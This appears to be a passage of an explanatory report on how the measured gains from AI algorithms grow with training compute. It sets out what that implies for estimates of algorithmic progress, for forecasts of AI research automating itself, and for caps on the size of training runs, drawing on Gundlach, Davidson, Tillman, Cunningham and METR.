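To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, one would then have to divide this increase by the growth in training compute between the two models, but the published record of losses does not include that growth.

Outside evaluators with access to internal data face restrictions on what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

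## What a gain that grows with compute implies for rates of progress

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are yearly rates, such as the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues found for the most capable models. These rates compare new models with a reference algorithm. If the gain over that algorithm grows with training compute, the rate can be well above zero even in a year when developers change nothing except how much training compute they use.

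### The same models at 63% a year and at 0%

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute. That compute rises about 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable AI models. The series' compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over dense transformers, which lack mixture of experts, stays at 2.

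The growth relative to LSTMs comes entirely from the gap between the fitted scaling exponents, 0.089 for the older-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM:

1. The developer trains the same transformer on 4.1 times as much compute. Its loss above the irreducible part falls by 12%, because 4.1^(−0.089) is 0.88.
2. An LSTM improves more slowly, so it needs 6.5 times as much compute for the same 12% fall.
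3. The compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer has therefore risen 6.5-fold, while the transformer's own compute has risen 4.1-fold. The gain is the ratio of the two, so it has grown by a factor of 6.5/4.1, or 1.59.

That is 59% a year without any new ideas, and rounding in the published exponents could account for the difference from 63%. The dense transformer, in contrast, needs exactly 4.1 times as much compute each year to keep up with the mixture-of-experts model, so the compute ratio between them stays at 2.

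Gundlach and colleagues' published factors also give the gain over a third reference, the "Kaplan" transformer, whose budget leans too heavily towards model size:

| Reference algorithm | Gain at 2017 budgets | Gain at 2023 budgets | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 200 | 3,360 | 60% |
| "Kaplan" transformer | 2.6 | 9.6 | 24% |
| Dense modern transformer | 2 | 2 | 0% |

An analyst who uses the LSTM as the reference could keep measuring exponential progress for decades, even if new models were no improvement over the dense transformers that developers could already train.

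The 0% depends on the assumption that mixture of experts gives a 2-fold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (James Tillman, 2026) cites two later studies that contradict this. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. If they are right, the series would show some progress against dense transformers too, again without any new idea.

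### Rising compute recorded as better algorithms

The training compute of leading models has grown roughly exponentially, so a gain that grows as a power of compute also grows exponentially over time. In a chart of published results, such a gain would look like a steady stream of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that rising compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain much of the trend that earlier studies attributed to new algorithms.

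By the paper's own figures, if training compute had stayed at its 2017 level, the inventions behind the 3,360-fold total would have produced a gain of only 200-fold. Over the eleven years from 2012, progress would have averaged 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold. On a log scale, 35% of the recorded progress came from using existing inventions with more compute. That share is only as reliable as the extrapolated LSTM curve used to calculate it.

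This matters for forecasts that multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. Such forecasts are unaffected as long as both trends continue. If compute growth slows, however, they will be too high unless the forecaster also lowers the algorithmic rate. In the example above, if compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold, the transformer's gain over the LSTM would grow by 14% a year instead of 59%. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on energy, chips or permitted training runs could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as compute.

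*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Larger budgets can't explain progress towards a fixed target. Training time also falls when software uses the chips more fully, so the number of operations may have fallen by less. Even so, progress at modest scale seems to have been faster than the 1.5-fold a year that the paper takes from Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results.

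### What smaller developers gain

If the largest gains appear only with large amounts of compute, developers with little compute have benefited less from new algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from a decade of Moore's law, under which chip density doubles about every two years. They write that developers at the compute frontier have gained a factor of tens of thousands, but their revised total for 2023 is 3,360-fold.

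Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for developer-specific advantages in the results of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They controlled for release date and each developer's efficiency. Differences in training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance among the most capable models, while developers' own methods mattered more among less capable ones. This fits the idea that who benefits depends on compute, but doesn't test it. If every developer uses transformers, and transformers gain more from extra compute than older networks did, the regression attributes that additional gain to compute.

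*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which Gundlach co-wrote with Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, seems to argue the opposite. According to *AI* (2026), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the paper predicts that cheaper models will nearly catch up with expensive ones, because each increase in compute improves capability by less.

The two claims are compatible because one concerns compute and the other performance. On the fitted curve for the modern transformer, a developer with 10^20 FLOP has a loss 0.41 nats higher than one with 10^22 FLOP. If both raise their budgets 100-fold, the ratio between the budgets stays the same, but the gap in loss shrinks to 0.27 nats. The small developer gets closer in loss even though its algorithms are still worth less in compute terms. Whether a gap of 0.27 nats is small depends on how much it affects useful tasks.

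### A model in which progress can stop

The debate over forecasts is mainly about what happens if AI systems take over AI research while the supply of chips stays nearly fixed. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could then keep speeding up its own progress without more people or compute. Most models of this process use a simple rule for capability:

C = A × T

T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Analysts can't observe A, so they calculate it as C/T and attribute whatever compute doesn't explain to better algorithms. The rule C = A × T sets no upper limit on A, so under this rule better algorithms can raise capability indefinitely at fixed compute.

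Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The smaller of A and T now limits capability, so at fixed compute capability can never rise above T². Suppose algorithms (A) are at 100 and compute (T) is at 10. Capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because compute is still the limit, but doubling compute to 20 raises capability to 400. An analyst still using the simple rule would divide capability by compute, get an A of 10 before the doubling and 20 after it, and report that algorithms had become twice as efficient, although they hadn't changed.

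The LSTM experiments support a growth rate between those of the two rules. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match it, the older-style transformer's capability grows as T^1.33 when its design stays the same. The simple rule predicts T^1, and the alternative predicts T² whenever algorithms are ahead of compute. The experiments show that one past invention became more valuable with scale, but they give no sign of a ceiling and can't show that new inventions would stop helping at fixed compute.

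Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs, and researchers short of compute could not have tested methods that need large ones. If compute stopped growing, developers or AI systems might look for methods suited to the compute they had. Economists call this directed technical change. The argument assumes that such methods exist and that nobody has looked hard for them. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 gives the argument some support.

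Scale dependence also affects the paper's rough test of whether AI progress could now sustain its own acceleration. The test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' combined benchmark score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and conclude that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Their calculation leaves out scale dependence. If efficiency at fixed compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same formula would require 42%.

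### Measuring against last year's methods

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence makes such an explosion only slightly less likely. He bases the argument on a ratio, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. In his models, AI systems that have taken over AI research improve their own software faster and faster on fixed hardware if r is above 1, and progress fades if r is below 1.

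Estimates of r from recent history are too high for this scenario because they include gains that came from rising compute, which would be missing here. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with its 2025 methods on 10^25 FLOP, then another with its 2026 methods on 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain is about 3.3. Training a model with the 2026 methods on the old budget of 10^25 FLOP would remove the effect of rising compute. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

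Davidson guesses that companies compare new methods with their own recent ones, and that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from the simpler calculation. If so, most of the effect in the LSTM example disappears, because last year's models were also transformers and the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out of the comparison.

Only a change in the scaling exponent between the old and new methods inflates the estimate. From the power laws used throughout the scaling experiments, the inflation is:

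(growth in compute)^(α_new/α_old − 1)

In Davidson's example, compute triples and the estimate is 1.33 times too high, so the new methods would need an exponent 26% larger than the old ones. That would be an unusually large gain for one year, since replacing the LSTM with the older-style transformer raised the exponent by about 33%. The four later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested together raised it by about 4%. If a year's progress resembled those refinements, the estimate would be about 5% too high.

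More frequent measurement also reduces the inflation. If the exponent rose by the same 26% over the year but the company compared methods every three months, the year's total inflation would fall from 33% to about 7%, because each method would have had less time to benefit from rising compute.

This supports Davidson's conclusion for architecture changes like those of recent years. But mixture of experts and reinforcement learning may depend on scale much more than the four refinements do. A small correction could also matter if r is close to 1. If research inputs triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Davidson's two gains give r values of 1.10 and 0.83, on opposite sides of the threshold.

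Davidson's calculation also takes the discovery of new methods as given. Josephson argued in 2025 that the most valuable methods are hard to find without a lot of compute, because they look useless or even harmful in small tests. Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to show which methods improve with scale. If Josephson is right, fixed compute would make new methods harder to find as well as less valuable, but a company that already had enough chips for such experiments could keep finding them.

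### Forecasts that could move either way

Tillman starts from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, which estimated a 21,400-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2025 along the historical path of rising compute. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer itself, so progress since then looks much slower. The doubling times also depend on the period chosen. The revised totals of 3,360 and 200, spread over 2012 to 2023, give doubling times of 11 and 17 months.

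These numbers suggest slower progress if compute stops growing, but Tillman argues that scale dependence also makes the past a poorer guide. He pictures separate pools of possible improvements, each accessible only at a certain level of compute. The pool available at 10^32 FLOP might be far richer than the one at 10^27, so an attempt to automate AI research at 10^32 FLOP could succeed where an earlier one would have failed. The lower forecast assumes that pools at different scales are alike, while the higher one assumes that they can differ greatly. Experiments below those scales can't test which assumption is right.

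Tillman also concludes that if algorithmic progress at fixed compute is slow, a cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than people thought, and the case for also restricting algorithmic research would be weaker. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP, and its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. At that rate, a capped run in five years would match a run using 243 times as much compute today. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, it would match a run using about 25 times as much.

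He also concludes that governments would struggle to hold back algorithmic progress while compute kept growing, because scale makes a good method easier to notice. He argues that if nobody had found the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one trained that year might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so researchers could hardly miss it.

Both conclusions assume that what holds for pretraining loss also holds for the tasks people care about. Tillman thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before rewards can teach it anything, but he finds no conclusive evidence. Gains from data quality may instead shrink with scale, as Patel and Han warned, and Tillman cites a paper that found filtering eventually hurts large runs. Shrinking gains would make progress look faster at fixed compute than at the frontier.

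### Data that could decide the question

Davidson asks AI companies to publish how well their new methods perform at the previous year's training budget. Four results would be enough, from training both the old and new methods at both the old and new budgets. If the new methods' compute-equivalent gain is the same at both budgets, rising compute contributed nothing to the measured progress. If it is much larger at the new budget, the usual estimate of r is too high. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to measure algorithmic efficiency at several scales. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, and for spending on researchers, experiments and the AI systems that help with research, because r depends on how fast those inputs grow as well as on how fast algorithms improve.

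According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), OpenAI has published the pretraining perplexity of its models over time and called on other companies to do the same, but its record leaves out training compute.

In its investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guesses that AI's own contribution to research explains about 80% of the acceleration, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). This is evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. It doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, and Anthropic's redactions include METR's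 analysis of possible bottlenecks.
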